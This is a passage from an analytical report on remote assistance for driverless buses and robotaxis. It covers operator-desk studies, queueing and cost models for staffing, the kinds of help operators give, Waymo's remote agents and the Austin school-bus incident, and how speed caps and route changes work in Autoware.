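The participants were experienced drivers with little practice at monitoring, so the study shows what newcomers can do. It is also a poor test of boredom, because with nine vehicles a tempting stop came up almost every minute, and no trial lasted half as long as the ride in which Greenlee's drivers lost their concentration. A real fleet would probably be much quieter, and the results don't show whether watching five quiet buses for eight hours is easier than watching five busy ones for fifteen minutes.

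Bogg and Birrell (2026), in *Do Not Adjust Your Set!*, used the same experiment to examine alerts. Normally, a vehicle's border turned amber once it had stood still for ten seconds. In each trial, they left out this signal for one vehicle's last event. Participants then intervened more often, whether or not the vehicle needed help. The researchers had expected them to miss more of the vehicles that did.

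Bogg and Birrell attribute this to a psychological pressure to act on anything that stands still. In their view, the amber border eases that pressure by showing that the system has registered the delay. The explanation is plausible, but the altered event always came last for its vehicle, so participants may instead have become more willing to act as the trial went on. If the explanation is right, the amber border also has a drawback, because it reduced interventions even in the cases designed to call for one.

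More than half of the needless interventions (54%) involved vehicles that had stopped to let passengers on or off, which buses do all day. The longer a vehicle stood still, the more likely participants were to intervene (correlation 0.83). Someone who sees only the road ahead cannot tell a slow boarding from a fault. Some participants suggested adding a view of the cabin or messages about passengers' movements.

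The vehicle's own message influenced participants most. They intervened 92% of the time when it requested an intervention and left the vehicle alone 94% of the time when it did not. Much of this was sound judgement, since most stops needed no help. But it also suggests that people who watch a fleet rely heavily on the software's own status reports, which weakens the case for paying them to catch problems the software misses.

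### Tests of the operator's desk

Kettwich and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) designed a prototype desk for answering alerts in public-transport control centres that look after driverless shuttles. It has seven screens. The top three show video, and the three below them show the condition of a chosen shuttle, a list of faults and requests, and a map. The seventh is a touchscreen in the desk, where the operator can mark points for a new path.

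The layout follows a model by the psychologist Wickens, in which four things determine where people look: how much something stands out, how easy it is to look at, how often they expect it to change and how much it matters. The forward camera and the list of requests are therefore in the centre.

Kettwich and colleagues tested the design with operators from German public-transport control centres. The analysis covered twelve men, each with at least four years' experience. Because of the pandemic, they took part by video conference, clicking through a mock-up with still images. In the mock-up, they dealt with a steering fault, a possible obstacle and a suitcase blocking a door.

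They rated their workload between 3.5 and 6.0 on a scale that runs to 21. Their situation awareness was close to 3, the midpoint of a scale from 1 to 5. Kettwich and colleagues suggest that the low workload could justify giving each operator more shuttles, but the study is weak evidence for this because it used a mock-up in which problems came one at a time and nothing moved.

These professionals' comments may be more useful than their ratings. Several wanted colours to mark the most urgent alerts, such as emergency calls from passengers, and some wanted a sound for each new alert. Four wanted to know how many people were on board. Others thought seven screens were too many. Kettwich and colleagues recommend sounds only for top-priority alerts, because frequent noise would distract co-workers and people would stop taking it seriously.

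Schrank and colleagues then built a working version of the desk and tested it in simulation. None of the 34 participants was a professional operator, but all had the engineering or technical background that German law requires of a technical supervisor. The participants handled three kinds of request: allowing a vehicle to drive on after it had stopped at a reflecting puddle, marking a path round a parked car, and choosing a new route when a road was closed.

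In some trials, participants also had a memory task, which stood in for the workload of supervising other vehicles. They heard a digit every five seconds and had to say whether it matched the previous one or, in the harder version, the one before that.

On average, participants accepted a request within six to eight seconds and resolved it in another 29 to 54 seconds. The puddle took the least time because participants only had to decide to continue. They took about seven seconds longer with the harder memory task than with the easier one. Times with either task did not differ significantly from times with no memory task, but the trials without one always came first, so practice may have hidden some of the slowdown.

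These times come from alert people doing a familiar task. The experimenter had guided everyone through the same three kinds of request shortly before, and in the trials with a memory task the request came after only 25 seconds of driving. An operator who faces a new kind of problem after an hour with nothing to do will presumably take longer.

More recently, researchers at DLR have studied whether a computer can detect that an operator is overloaded. In *Multimodal Assessment of Mental Workload During Automated Vehicle Remote Assistance*, Walocha, Schrank and colleagues (2025) found that skin conductance and pupil size changed with the level of workload. The published statistics suggest that there were 37 participants. A program used such signals to sort the operators' workload into three levels and was right 58% of the time, compared with about 33% for guessing. The aim is to adapt the work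 to the operator's state, which might mean sending the next request to a colleague, but at 58% accuracy the program would often send it to the wrong person.

A simpler aid is an alert that the operator can feel. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026) compared visual, touch-based and combined signals for people supervising ground vehicles and aircraft. Touch-based and combined signals both improved self-rated awareness over visual signals alone, without adding to workload. This makes sense for an operator who already has several screens to watch.

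Studies outside the laboratory are rarer. *Design Recommendations for Operation Center HMIs in Automated Fleet Operations* (Schwindt-Drews and Abendroth, 2025) reports a field study that used questionnaires and interviews to evaluate desks for dispatchers and remote operators. According to UKRI's description of a British research project, *Situation awareness during the live operation of remote vehicles*, much current work relies on simulation, and the project proposes to study people who control real vehicles.

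### How many operators twenty buses need

Once operators respond to alerts instead of watching, the question is how long a bus has to wait for an operator. The mathematics used to calculate waiting times in call centres also applies here.

In a hypothetical fleet of 20 buses, each bus sends one request every two hours, and an operator takes three minutes on average to handle a request. The fleet then sends λ = 10 requests an hour, and one operator can complete μ = 20 an hour. The standard queueing model assumes that requests arrive at random, that handling times vary randomly around their average, and that the next free operator takes the request that has waited longest.

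With one operator, the share of time that person is busy is ρ = λ/μ = 0.5. The mean wait before they start on a request is

W = ρ / (μ − λ) = 0.5 / 10 hours = 3 minutes.

With two operators, a bus waits only if both are busy. Writing a for λ/μ, which is again 0.5, and B for (a²/2) / (1 − a/2), the probability of that is

P = B / (1 + a + B) = 0.1,

and the mean wait is

W = P / (2μ − λ) = 0.1 / 30 hours = 12 seconds.

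Average waiting times hide the long waits. With one operator, about 9% of requests wait more than ten minutes, or almost one an hour in this fleet. With two operators, fewer than one in a thousand wait that long.

The number of buses per operator is therefore a poor guide to service unless the size of the fleet is known too. The same assumptions give these results for other fleets:

| Buses | Operators | Buses per operator | Mean wait |
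|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 10 | 12 seconds |
| 20 | 1 | 20 | 3 minutes |
| 40 | 2 | 20 | 1 minute |
| 80 | 4 | 20 | 16 seconds |
| 30 | 1 | 30 | 9 minutes |
| 40 | 1 | 40 | The queue keeps growing |

With one operator for every 20 buses, the wait for an operator falls from three minutes to 16 seconds as the fleet grows, because a larger team is more likely to have someone free. This favours sharing one control room among several small fleets over giving each fleet its own.

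The result is also sensitive to the inputs. If each request took one minute, roughly the longest average in the DLR simulation, one operator could serve the 20 buses with a mean wait of 12 seconds. If each bus needed help as often as the Coventry vehicles made their tempting stops, and each request took three minutes, the queue would keep growing even with six operators working without a break.

Some problems take far longer than three minutes. *Introducing ROADS* (2025), which compares ways to guide automated vehicles through roadworks, discusses a question from earlier research: how many colleagues are needed to cover an operator's other vehicles when one needs their full attention? In the example, an operator who spends half an hour on an injured passenger leaves the other 19 buses to one colleague. During that time, the mean wait rises from 12 seconds towards three minutes.

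The model fails when requests do not arrive at random. A network fault or a flooded road can stop many buses together, as has happened in real services. If n buses call at once and each needs s minutes of an operator's time, c operators will clear the queue in about n × s / c minutes. For 20 buses and two operators, that is 20 × 3 / 2 = 30 minutes, and the average bus waits more than 13 minutes before an operator looks at it. Clearing the queue in six minutes would take ten operators, eight more than a normal day requires. Companies are unlikely to pay for that, so they have to plan for stopped buses to stand safely for half an hour without help.

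Continuous watching needs more people even on a normal day. At five vehicles each, the best figure from Coventry, 20 buses need four people to watch them. The Coventry watchers handed every intervention to someone else, so the fleet also needs the two operators who answer requests, for a total of six people.

### Whether the savings are real

Suppliers present the number of vehicles one operator can supervise as the main attraction. Olav Madland, chief executive of Applied Autonomy, whose software supports the control room in Stavanger, told the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita that it lets one operator support and supervise many vehicles at once. He expects this to cut operating costs considerably and keep routes running where companies cannot find drivers. Coventry University, describing a remote monitoring project, also notes that the business case for automated vehicles depends partly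 on labour costs, so it is essential that one person can look after several.

Christian Wolmar raised cost as an objection in "The useless bus" (August 2026). Whether such an objection succeeds depends largely on the ratio, as a simple sum shows. Let D be the hourly cost of a driver, O the hourly cost of a remote operator, n the number of buses per operator, and K the extra hourly cost of running a bus without a driver, including sensors, software, data connection and field staff. The driverless bus is cheaper if

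O/n + K < D, or n > O / (D − K).

If a driver costs €30 an hour, an operator €40, and the extra equipment and field staff €20 per bus, the service breaks even at four buses per operator. With one bus per operator, it costs €30 an hour more than using a driver. With ten buses per operator, it saves €6 per bus per hour, and with 20 it saves €8.

On these figures, whether remote supervision saves money depends on whether operators watch the buses continuously or wait for alerts. Continuous watching takes six people for 20 buses, or about 3.3 buses per person, which is just below the break-even point and so loses money. Two people who respond to alerts save €6 per bus per hour. Using only one person saves another €2, but the mean wait rises from 12 seconds to three minutes, and nobody else is available if that person is busy with an emergency. Most of the possible saving comes before the number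 of buses per person gets very high, so a company has little reason to maximise it.

The extra cost K matters just as much. If it reaches €30, the cost of the driver, no ratio can make the service cheaper. This is a serious problem for services that keep a representative on board, as planned in Stavanger, because that person's wages are part of K. Madland's other argument, the shortage of drivers, may still hold there if representatives are easier to recruit than drivers.

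Trials cannot settle how many vehicles one person can supervise, since many of them assign one supervisor to each vehicle. In *Remote management*, Barbier (2024) explains that her company, the transport operator Keolis, needs one remote manager per vehicle in French trials, whereas in commercial service one person may look after several. Keolis also wants to bring vehicles from different manufacturers into one control centre, which would help small fleets reach a profitable ratio of vehicles to managers.

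### Training

Barbier assigns responsibility for the vehicle to the remote manager, on conditions that include proper training. The content of that training is much less settled than the formal qualifications. Shi and colleagues leave to future research what skills and training remote operators need, including whether assistance and remote driving require different courses. UKRI's project description identifies a pressing need to find out how operators' situation awareness changes with experience.

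The training in the DLR simulation is an example of a minimal course. The experimenter explained each screen, participants explored the desk for five to ten minutes, and then they worked through every type of request with guidance. After that, they could handle routine requests in about a minute. The training covered the equipment and the standard procedure, but not what to do when the procedure doesn't fit.

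Staff from existing control centres would already have some of the other skills needed. The professionals in Kettwich and colleagues' test already dealt with accidents, medical emergencies and breakdowns, kept passengers informed, and worked with drivers, technicians and the emergency services. Even so, the researchers think companies may need a separate, specially trained group, because supervising driverless vehicles differs substantially from ordinary control-centre work.

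The experiments suggest that such a group should practise telling a slow boarding from a fault, and leaving a bus alone when it is only waiting, since some of the interventions in Coventry were needless. Trainees also need to practise checking the vehicle's message against the camera picture, including cases where the message is wrong. To reduce errors in judging speed and distance, they should train with the actual cameras and learn how far away a car on the screen really is.

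Quiet periods and sudden rushes are harder to teach, since a short course made up of one problem after another contains neither. A simulator session could include an hour with nothing to do followed by one urgent request, or 20 requests at once. When 20 arrive together, the trainee has to decide which bus to help first, and a bus with smoke in the cabin should come before one that has stopped at a puddle.

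## Answering a vehicle that asks for help

A driverless bus is travelling at 25 km/h along a street with one lane each way when it comes up behind a delivery van stopped in its lane. It brakes gently because some passengers are standing. At 1 m/s², it needs about seven seconds and 24 metres to stop. Many vehicles that block a lane are only waiting in traffic, so it makes sense for the software to wait a little before it calls for help.

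Fifteen seconds later, the van is still there. The bus sends the control room its camera pictures, a list of the objects it has detected and a question. The operator opens the request and looks for signs that the van will stay, such as an empty cab or someone carrying parcels into a shop. This may take up to about a minute, as in the DLR simulation. If the operator approves an overtake, the software checks the approval against what the bus's sensors detect at that moment, then starts the overtake, waits or rejects it.

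The software needs this last check because the operator cannot tell from the picture whether the road will stay clear. Suppose the bus sets off two seconds after the operator's last look and drives 30 metres in the oncoming lane at 10 km/h, which takes 11 seconds. In those 13 seconds, an oncoming car at 50 km/h covers 180 metres. A car at that distance is about 17 pixels wide in a camera picture that is 1,920 pixels wide and covers 60 degrees, so an operator can easily miss it.

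The operator is therefore most useful for facts that stay true for a while. If the van's driver has gone into a shop, they will probably still be there in half a minute. A gap in traffic can close in seconds, so the software has to judge it.

Companies describe the check in similar terms. Interiano (2026) explains in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that the software in Aurora's driverless lorries acts on a suggestion only if it can find a safe way to do so. May Mobility, which works with transit authorities, states in its own letter that its software can reject, adjust or delay what an agent suggests. The robotaxi company Waymo cites a video in which its car waits to follow a suggested path because a cyclist is about to enter it.

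If the software rejects the operator's answer, the bus stays where it is. The operator can try a different answer, or the company can send someone out, as the robotaxi company Motional does. An answer can also arrive too late. If a van blocking the bus drives off while the operator is still studying the picture, the software has to discard the instruction to go round it.

Hans and Walter (2025), in *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving*, point out that this procedure works only once the vehicle has stopped, even if the stop holds up traffic. They regard remote assistance as a last resort for getting a vehicle through a difficult place. Hans has a commercial interest in the comparison because he works for Vay, a company that sells remote driving, but the point about stopping agrees with the EU's standstill condition.

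Parr, Harvey and colleagues also examined the parked van, among other situations, in a 2024 study of remote operators' work. They used operator sequence diagrams, which have a column for each party and arrows showing who does what and in which order. The parties were the computer system, the passenger, the remote operator and outsiders such as recovery crews. One analyst drew the first versions, two specialists independently drew their own, and the researchers then combined them.

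In the diagram for a blocked path, the operator has 11 tasks. Eight are what Parr and colleagues call remote management, mostly instructing the vehicle and coordinating the response. Two involve helping passengers or people nearby, and one is remote driving. Across all eight published scenarios, two of the 83 tasks are remote driving, and the operator drives remotely only when everything else has failed.

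Parr and colleagues caution that the counts do not show how long each task takes or how important it is. They also assume a passenger who does everything the operator asks. The diagrams are still useful because they show that handling a request involves more than pressing "yes". For example, somebody has to explain to the passengers why the bus has stopped.

### Five kinds of answer

An operator can help the bus past the van in several ways. *Survey on Teleoperation Concepts for Automated Vehicles* (Majstorović, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) arranges the methods in the research literature by how much of the software's work the human takes over. Methods that leave more to the software need more of it to be working. An operator who can only correct the list of detected objects, for example, cannot help a bus whose path planning has failed.

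The smallest contribution an operator can make is to confirm what an object is. In one method, the vehicle sends a list of the objects it has detected and a grid map, which is a plan of its surroundings divided into small cells. The operator sees both in three dimensions with video overlaid, draws a polygon around the doubtful object and marks the area as free or blocked. This suits a bus that has stopped for a cloud of steam or a plastic bag. In the case of the van, the operator would confirm that it is parked and not queueing, and the software could then plan its own way past.

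The operator has to know what the object is and where it ends. If the polygon is slightly too large, it can also erase a bollard beside a plastic bag. Majstorović and colleagues assume that this method gives the operator the least work, since the software still does all the planning. But the software can hardly check the operator's answer about an object it could not identify itself.

The operator can also approve a manoeuvre that the software proposes. At Motional, the vehicle sends a plan with its request, and the operator approves it or suggests another, such as two lane changes in a row to get past a congested pick-up area. The operator has to judge whether the manoeuvre is sensible and legal, and whether there is room to finish it. For example, a bus that pulls into the oncoming lane to pass a parked van could get stuck there if a second van is parked just beyond the first.

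Approving requests can become a habit, because most proposals are sound. The fleet of 20 buses in the earlier queueing example would send 160 requests in a 16-hour day. If one proposal in a hundred is unsafe, an operator who approves everything without looking is right 99% of the time, but still approves one or two unsafe manoeuvres a day. The company could not detect this from response times and approval rates, so it would have to test its operators with requests they ought to refuse.

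An operator can also choose among several paths. Under the method that Majstorović and colleagues call interactive path planning, the software works as follows:

1. It grows many possible paths through the free space on its grid map, using a partly random search that favours smooth paths and avoids crossing lane markings.
2. It groups similar paths together and keeps the best one from each group.
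3. It draws these paths over the camera picture, and the operator picks one.
4. It adjusts the chosen path to keep clear of obstacles, and the vehicle follows it.

When a vehicle is stuck behind a stopped van, the operator might see one path to the left, through the oncoming lane, and another to the right, across a cycle lane. To choose well, they need to know what the map leaves out, for example, that the van's driver is about to get out on the right. The list of options can mislead them into picking the less bad of two bad paths, so the screen also needs a way to refuse both. Because all the paths come from the same map, an obstacle missing from it can block every one.

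If none of the software's paths is suitable, the operator can draw one by placing waypoints, usually by clicking on a camera image or a map. The software joins the points into a path, which the vehicle follows as closely as its surroundings allow. According to *Should Teleoperation Be like Driving in a Car?* (2024), the vehicle recalculates its course and reacts to moving obstacles as it drives. Majstorović and colleagues describe a more unusual version in which the operator drives a simulated vehicle through a virtual copy of the scene, and the real vehicle repeats the drive.

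Waypoints require the operator to judge distance and clearance, and small slips can have large effects. On a flat road, a click that is p pixels too high or too low misplaces a point by roughly

error = p × d² / (h × f),

where d is the distance to the point, h is the height of the camera and f is the camera's focal length in pixels. For the camera in the earlier example, f is about 1,660. If it is mounted 2.5 metres above the road, a five-pixel slip moves a point 10 metres away by 12 centimetres, but moves a point 40 metres away by 1.9 metres. A bus following the second point could start to pull back in before it had cleared the van. A map seen from above avoids this particular error, provided the software has placed the van correctly on it.

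The software should refuse a path that cuts through the van, so many mistakes of this kind will only cause a delay. Majstorović and colleagues note that waypoints can lead to slow stop-and-go driving, because the operator has little influence once the vehicle is moving. But the method tolerates connection delays well.

In the last kind of answer, the operator relaxes a driving rule. For example, the van may have a clear path but be unable to take it because its software is programmed not to cross a solid line. The operator then permits the van to cross the line at that one place. Parr and colleagues cite earlier work that includes such permissions among the remote operator's tasks.

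The operator needs to know when the law allows an exception and why the rule applies at that spot. A solid line often marks a bend or the brow of a hill, where neither people nor the bus's sensors can see oncoming traffic. The permission can also cover too much road. If the operator lifts the rule for the whole street when the bus needs only 30 metres, the bus may cross the line again at a bend. Even a well-built vehicle offers limited protection against these errors, because the operator has lifted one of the rules its software would otherwise check.

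When the operator goes beyond these five and sets both the vehicle's path and its speed, or steers it, Majstorović and colleagues classify this as remote driving.

The order is useful for designing software but doesn't rank the answers by danger. An operator who draws a whole path through a van will probably do no harm, because the sensors detect the van, but giving a single wrong fact about something the software cannot recognise may cause a serious mistake.

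### Asking at every junction: Texas A&M and Stavanger

Requests for help are meant to be exceptions in most services, but Texas A&M University planned in 2019 to make them a routine part of the journey, according to METRO Magazine's *Texas A&M adding tech to remotely control autonomous shuttle* (2019). Its shuttles struggled at four-way stops, junctions where every driver must stop and then set off roughly in order of arrival. Srikanth Saripalli, who oversaw the project, had found over six months that safety drivers had to step in most often at these junctions.

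The university therefore brought in Designated Driver, a company from Portland, Oregon. In the first phase, remote staff would authorise the shuttle to proceed at each such junction. Later, they would also be able to send it alternative routes round unexpected obstacles. The system was eventually meant to replace the safety driver, while a "safety navigator" stayed on board to help passengers. Whether the service reached that stage is unconfirmed.

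The plan required remote operators to judge whose turn it was at a four-way stop, which is difficult because the answer changes every few seconds. On a 15-minute loop with four such junctions, each shuttle would request permission 16 times an hour. At 30 seconds per request, each shuttle would take up eight minutes of an operator's time every hour, so one operator could not keep up with eight shuttles.

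Engineers can also work on problems that recur at known places. Motional reports that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% by March 2026, after it improved how its vehicles change lanes and avoid obstacles. These are shares, so they do not show how much the total number of requests fell.

Stavanger's bus must also get permission for ordinary manoeuvres, such as changing lanes or overtaking, so that it never puts itself in a dangerous situation. The bus is an e-ATAK, an electric model from the Turkish manufacturer Karsan, with an automated driving system from Adastec. Applied Autonomy's xFlow software links it to the control room. According to Tu.no, operators can follow the bus continuously through live cameras over 5G, and they help when it asks for help.

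The bus had run with a safety driver for a little over three years before the road authority gave its approval. The 2.6-kilometre route included traffic lights, roundabouts and a tunnel, and the bus typically travelled at 40 km/h. The approval covers a much longer route. The authority gave it despite a collision in Gothenburg, where a tram ran into the back of another Karsan bus that had been on the road for an hour. That bus had a safety driver on board, and later investigations suggested that the automated system was not to blame.

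It is unconfirmed whether the bus stops while it waits for permission. At 40 km/h, it covers 11 metres a second. If the operator is already watching and answers within five seconds, the bus travels up to 56 metres, so it could ask a little in advance and keep moving. If the operator was not already watching and takes 35 seconds, roughly the fastest average in the DLR simulation, the bus would travel almost 400 metres, so it would normally have to stop or stay behind the obstacle.

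Keeping the bus moving therefore requires an operator to watch it continuously, with the staffing costs described earlier. If the bus instead stops and waits, every parked van delays the passengers.

Bad weather could also weaken the operator's judgement. Tu.no reports that the bus's lidar and thermal cameras have worked particularly well in Stavanger's frequent fog and rain, when a human driver sees little. An operator with only ordinary camera pictures would then approve manoeuvres with a worse view than the software has. They could still catch an odd decision, such as an attempt to overtake a queue at a red light, but could not reliably judge whether the next lane was clear.

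### Waymo's account of its agents

In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven American companies about their remote staff. Waymo gave the most detailed reply. It describes its staff in a letter to the senator and in a public statement of the same date, *Advice, not control* (2026).

Waymo's agents do not watch vehicles continuously. A car sends a request when more context might help, even if the software could confidently proceed without it. The system assigns the request to an available agent trained for that type of question. The agent might check whether a passenger has left something dirty or suggest a path around an obstacle. The exchange usually lasts seconds, and the agent is then available for other requests. A separate team, based entirely in the United States, handles collisions and talks to the police.

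Waymo states that its software resolves the vast majority of requests before an agent answers. This supports the company's claim that its cars do not depend on remote staff. It also means that the cars use agents' answers mostly when the software couldn't settle the request in time. An agent's average accuracy over all requests could therefore be much higher than their accuracy in those cases.

About 70 agents are on duty at any time for a fleet of some 3,000 cars, which provide more than 400,000 rides a week. That is one agent for every 43 cars, although not every car will be on the road. The same figures allow a rough estimate of how much human attention is available for each trip:

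70 agents × 168 hours a week / 400,000 trips ≈ 0.029 hours, or 106 seconds.

This is an upper limit, because it includes idle time and the collision team. Still, if a typical answer took ten seconds, the staff could give several answers on every trip. The small number of agents therefore doesn't prove that the cars rarely need help.

Only the companies could settle the question, but *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that all seven refused to disclose how often their staff intervene. Waymo treats the figure as a trade secret, along with any record of crashes or near misses to which remote assistance contributed. Motional states that it has had no such crashes or near misses.

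Waymo says it scores agents on correctness and speed, withdraws their certification immediately after a mistake and makes everyone requalify every six months. The certification company TÜV SÜD audited the programme in 2025 and confirmed that it followed the industry's guidance on remote assistance. An audit of this kind can establish that the training exists and that agents do not drive, but it does not provide an error rate.

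### The wrong answer in Austin

The best-documented mistake by a remote agent happened in Austin, Texas, on the morning of 12 January 2026. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, described the sequence of events in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

A school bus had stopped to pick up children on a road with no central barrier. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so Texas law required drivers in both directions to stop. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first to stop. Three other vehicles then drove past the bus.

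A Waymo car sent its remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another vehicle went past before an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered no. The car then drove past the school bus while the stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and none hit anyone.

The software was right to stop, and it set off again after an agent gave it false information. Formally, the agent had very little control, since they only answered a question about an object and did not choose a path or approve a manoeuvre. But their answer in effect lifted a traffic rule, because the car no longer had any reason to treat the bus as one it had to wait for.

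The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey argues that the incident casts doubt on the companies' assurances that their software would ignore dangerous advice. The incident does cast doubt on them, though the assurances differ. Waymo writes that its software can reject suggestions and is designed to refuse unsafe paths. But the agent's answer didn't suggest a path that the software could refuse, and the way past the school bus may have been physically clear. Zoox, another robotaxi company, goes further and writes that its vehicle would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality", but no vehicle can guarantee that when it relies on a person to tell it what the situation is.

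The senator's office also asks whether the agent held an American driving licence and whether a slow connection had left them with an outdated picture, but neither seems a likely explanation. The agent was in Michigan, although about half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines. Waymo gives the typical one-way delay to its American centres as 150 milliseconds, and the stop arms were out before the car sent its question and still out when it drove past. An unclear picture, a hurried look or the sight of other vehicles driving past could better explain the answer, but the NTSB has not yet determined the cause. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expects the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

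Published accounts of Waymo cars illegally passing stopped school buses identify a remote agent's wrong answer only in the January case. Texas officials had counted at least 19 illegal passes before the company issued a recall in December 2025, a software update for 3,067 vehicles, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). By late January, the school district had counted about two dozen, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026). Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus* reports one more on 25 March.

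Waymo responded that none of the incidents involved a collision and that it was confident its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers. Five other vehicles also passed the bus on 12 January, which gives the comparison some support. But the remote agent deserves little credit, because the Waymo car passed the bus too.

### Whether the human makes the vehicle safer

How much an operator's decision improves safety depends on what the vehicle would have done without it. In one arrangement, the operator can veto overtaking even when the software has assessed it as safe. Each refusal of an unsafe manoeuvre then makes the bus safer, and an inattentive operator who approves everything leaves it no less safe than it would be with no operator. The permission in Stavanger appears to work like this.

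In the other arrangement, the vehicle stays where it is until the operator allows it to move. If the operator approves by mistake, the vehicle makes a manoeuvre it would not otherwise have made. The agent in Austin was in this position, as were the staff who were supposed to send Texas A&M's shuttles across junctions.

The expected number of dangerous releases is

N × q × e × (1 − c),

where N is the number of requests, q is the share in which driving on would be dangerous, e is the share of those in which the operator wrongly lets the vehicle go, and c is the share of wrong answers that the software catches. Take the fleet with 160 requests a day. Suppose that driving on would be dangerous in 5% of cases, that the operator gets 2% of those wrong and that the software catches half the errors. The result is 0.08 a day, or one dangerous release every 12 or 13 days. If the software catches none,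 there is one about every six days.

These inputs are invented, and no company has published the real ones. But the formula shows why an average value for c would be misleading. Software is good at catching a path that runs into a van, but bad at catching a false answer to a question the vehicle sent. A company that reports a high rejection rate for bad advice may have measured mainly bad paths.

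A company can also turn a veto into a release without changing the operator's screen. If engineers know that a person will approve each overtake, they may let the software propose bolder ones. At May Mobility, an agent's approval allows manoeuvres that may take the vehicle outside its pre-approved driving behaviour.

Wrongly releasing a vehicle is a risk, but so is leaving it stopped in the road. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) collects cases in which stopped robotaxis obstructed traffic or emergency services, including complaints from San Francisco's transport agency about cars that blocked buses and trams. An operator who gets such a vehicle moving makes the street safer and speeds up traffic. In Austin, by contrast, there was little to gain from releasing the car. If the agent had answered yes, the car would presumably have waited only until the children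 were on board.

Remote staff contribute least to avoiding sudden collisions. Waymo says that requests to its agents are not designed for that purpose. After one of its cars hit a student, the remote agent helped by calling the emergency services and later directing the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB.

A company could reduce the risk of wrong releases by requiring a second person to confirm any answer that lets the vehicle pass a school bus or cross a solid line. One person could still tell it to keep waiting. If two people each made the mistake 2% of the time, independently, both would make it in only one case in 2,500. The gain would be smaller in practice because both would look at the same poor picture. The second check would also take more staff time, though only for a few types of question.

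Senator Edward J. Markey has announced a bill that, according to his office, covers where remote staff may work, how long the connection may delay their messages, what qualifications they need and what companies must report. Limits on location or delay would probably not have changed the answer in Austin. The reporting requirement could be more useful than these limits if it makes companies publish how often their staff answer and how often those answers are wrong.

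## Changing speed, route and stops

Operators sometimes send instructions that the vehicle has not requested. They may need to slow buses where fog covers part of a line, hold them for a late connecting train, or reroute them when firefighters close a street. The bus may be driving normally at the time, so its software has to fit the change into a journey already under way.

Suppliers publish little about how operators change a vehicle's speed, route or stops. EasyMile, a French maker of driverless shuttles, lists talking to passengers, switching accessories on and off, starting or resuming missions, recording logs and "rearming" a vehicle among the things its control-centre staff can do. Rearming presumably means making the vehicle ready to drive again after a stop. The company lists no command for changing speed. It says customers can change routes and timings, but does not say whether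 a change takes effect at once, at the next stop or only after a restart.

More detail is available for Autoware, open-source driving software with public documentation. Its interfaces suggest the following timings.

| Instruction | When it takes effect in Autoware |
|---|---|
| Lower the speed limit | While the bus is moving, as soon as gentle braking allows |
| Hold the bus at a stop | At the next stop |
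| Skip the next stop | While the bus is moving, if the software accepts the new route |
| Skip a later stop | When the bus leaves the stop before it |
| Divert to another road | While the bus is moving, if the software accepts the new route |
| Close an area | When each bus has a route that avoids it |
| End the run | At the next stop, or at a new destination |

Other systems may differ, and a company can replace Autoware's own route planning with that of an existing fleet system. Autoware checks the driving plan in a component separate from the planning modules, so changing the planner does not remove the check.

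### A speed cap is not a brake

If an operator caps a bus's speed at 20 km/h in fog, the software still chooses the actual speed within that limit. It slows to 10 km/h behind a cyclist, for example, and stops at red lights. But an operator who uses a pedal to control acceleration or braking from a distance is driving remotely.

The cap also takes time to work. According to Autoware's *Velocity Smoother*, the software applies an outside limit from the point where the vehicle can reach it without exceeding set values for deceleration and jerk, which is how abruptly the deceleration changes. In an older version, TIER IV's *Motion Velocity Smoother*, the default limit on deceleration is 0.5 m/s², half the gentle braking in the earlier example of the delivery van. A shuttle travelling at 36 km/h (10 m/s) that receives a cap of 18 km/h (5 m/s) then needs

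t = (10 − 5) / 0.5 = 10 seconds

and covers

d = (10² − 5²) / (2 × 0.5) = 75 metres,

plus a little more while the braking builds up.

This makes a cap useless in an emergency. Suppose a child steps out 20 metres ahead of the shuttle, and the shuttle covers half that distance in the one second the operator needs to react. Even if the operator then sets the cap to zero, the shuttle will still be travelling at 34 km/h when it reaches the child, unless the software has already braked on its own. A speed command in Autoware can include its own braking limits, so engineers could make the cap slow the shuttle more quickly, but the operator's one-second delay would remain.

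The operator cannot use a speed cap to make the bus go faster than its other limits allow. Autoware's *External Velocity Limit Selector* collects the limits from the control room and the software's own modules, and applies the lowest. If a module has set 30 km/h and the operator enters 60, the limit stays at 30. The speed limits stored in the map are separate, so a high cap from the control room does not replace them.

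An operator can still cause a bus to speed up by lifting a speed cap too early. For example, the operator might lift a cap set for fog because the fog has cleared at the control room, when it is still thick on the road. The bus would then return to its normal limit in poor visibility. Its software should slow the bus if it recognises the fog, but the operator presumably set the cap to avoid relying on that.

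Slowing every bus on one stretch of road is harder than slowing a single bus. Autoware's command contains a maximum speed and limits on braking, but apparently no location. To slow every bus on a foggy bridge, the fleet software would have to send each one a speed cap as it approached and withdraw the cap after it crossed. If the software failed to withdraw a cap, that bus would continue along the line at the reduced speed until somebody noticed.

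The law barely covers speed caps. The EU's list of six tasks for remote operators does not include changing the speed. A cap leaves the driving with the software, so it does not obviously break the ban on remote driving, but a manufacturer would have to explain to the approval authority how it fits the rules. In France, a cap's legal classification may depend on how engineers have built it. An operator who puts a bus into a slower bad-weather mode is changing its operating mode, which counts as remote intervention. The French Ministry for Transportation says the switch can also count as an instruction to the navigation system if it changes journey times.

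### Stops, diversions and closed roads

Autoware handles one destination at a time. According to Autoware's *Routing*, waypoints are only places the vehicle passes through, and a separate application has to divide a route with several stops into legs and switch between them. By default, Autoware puts the bus into a stopped mode at the end of each leg.

To hold a bus at a stop, the fleet application only has to delay the next leg. If a train is three minutes late, for example, the bus waits at the station until the application sends it on. If the hold arrives just after the bus has left, it takes effect only at the next stop, and the passengers from the train miss their connection.

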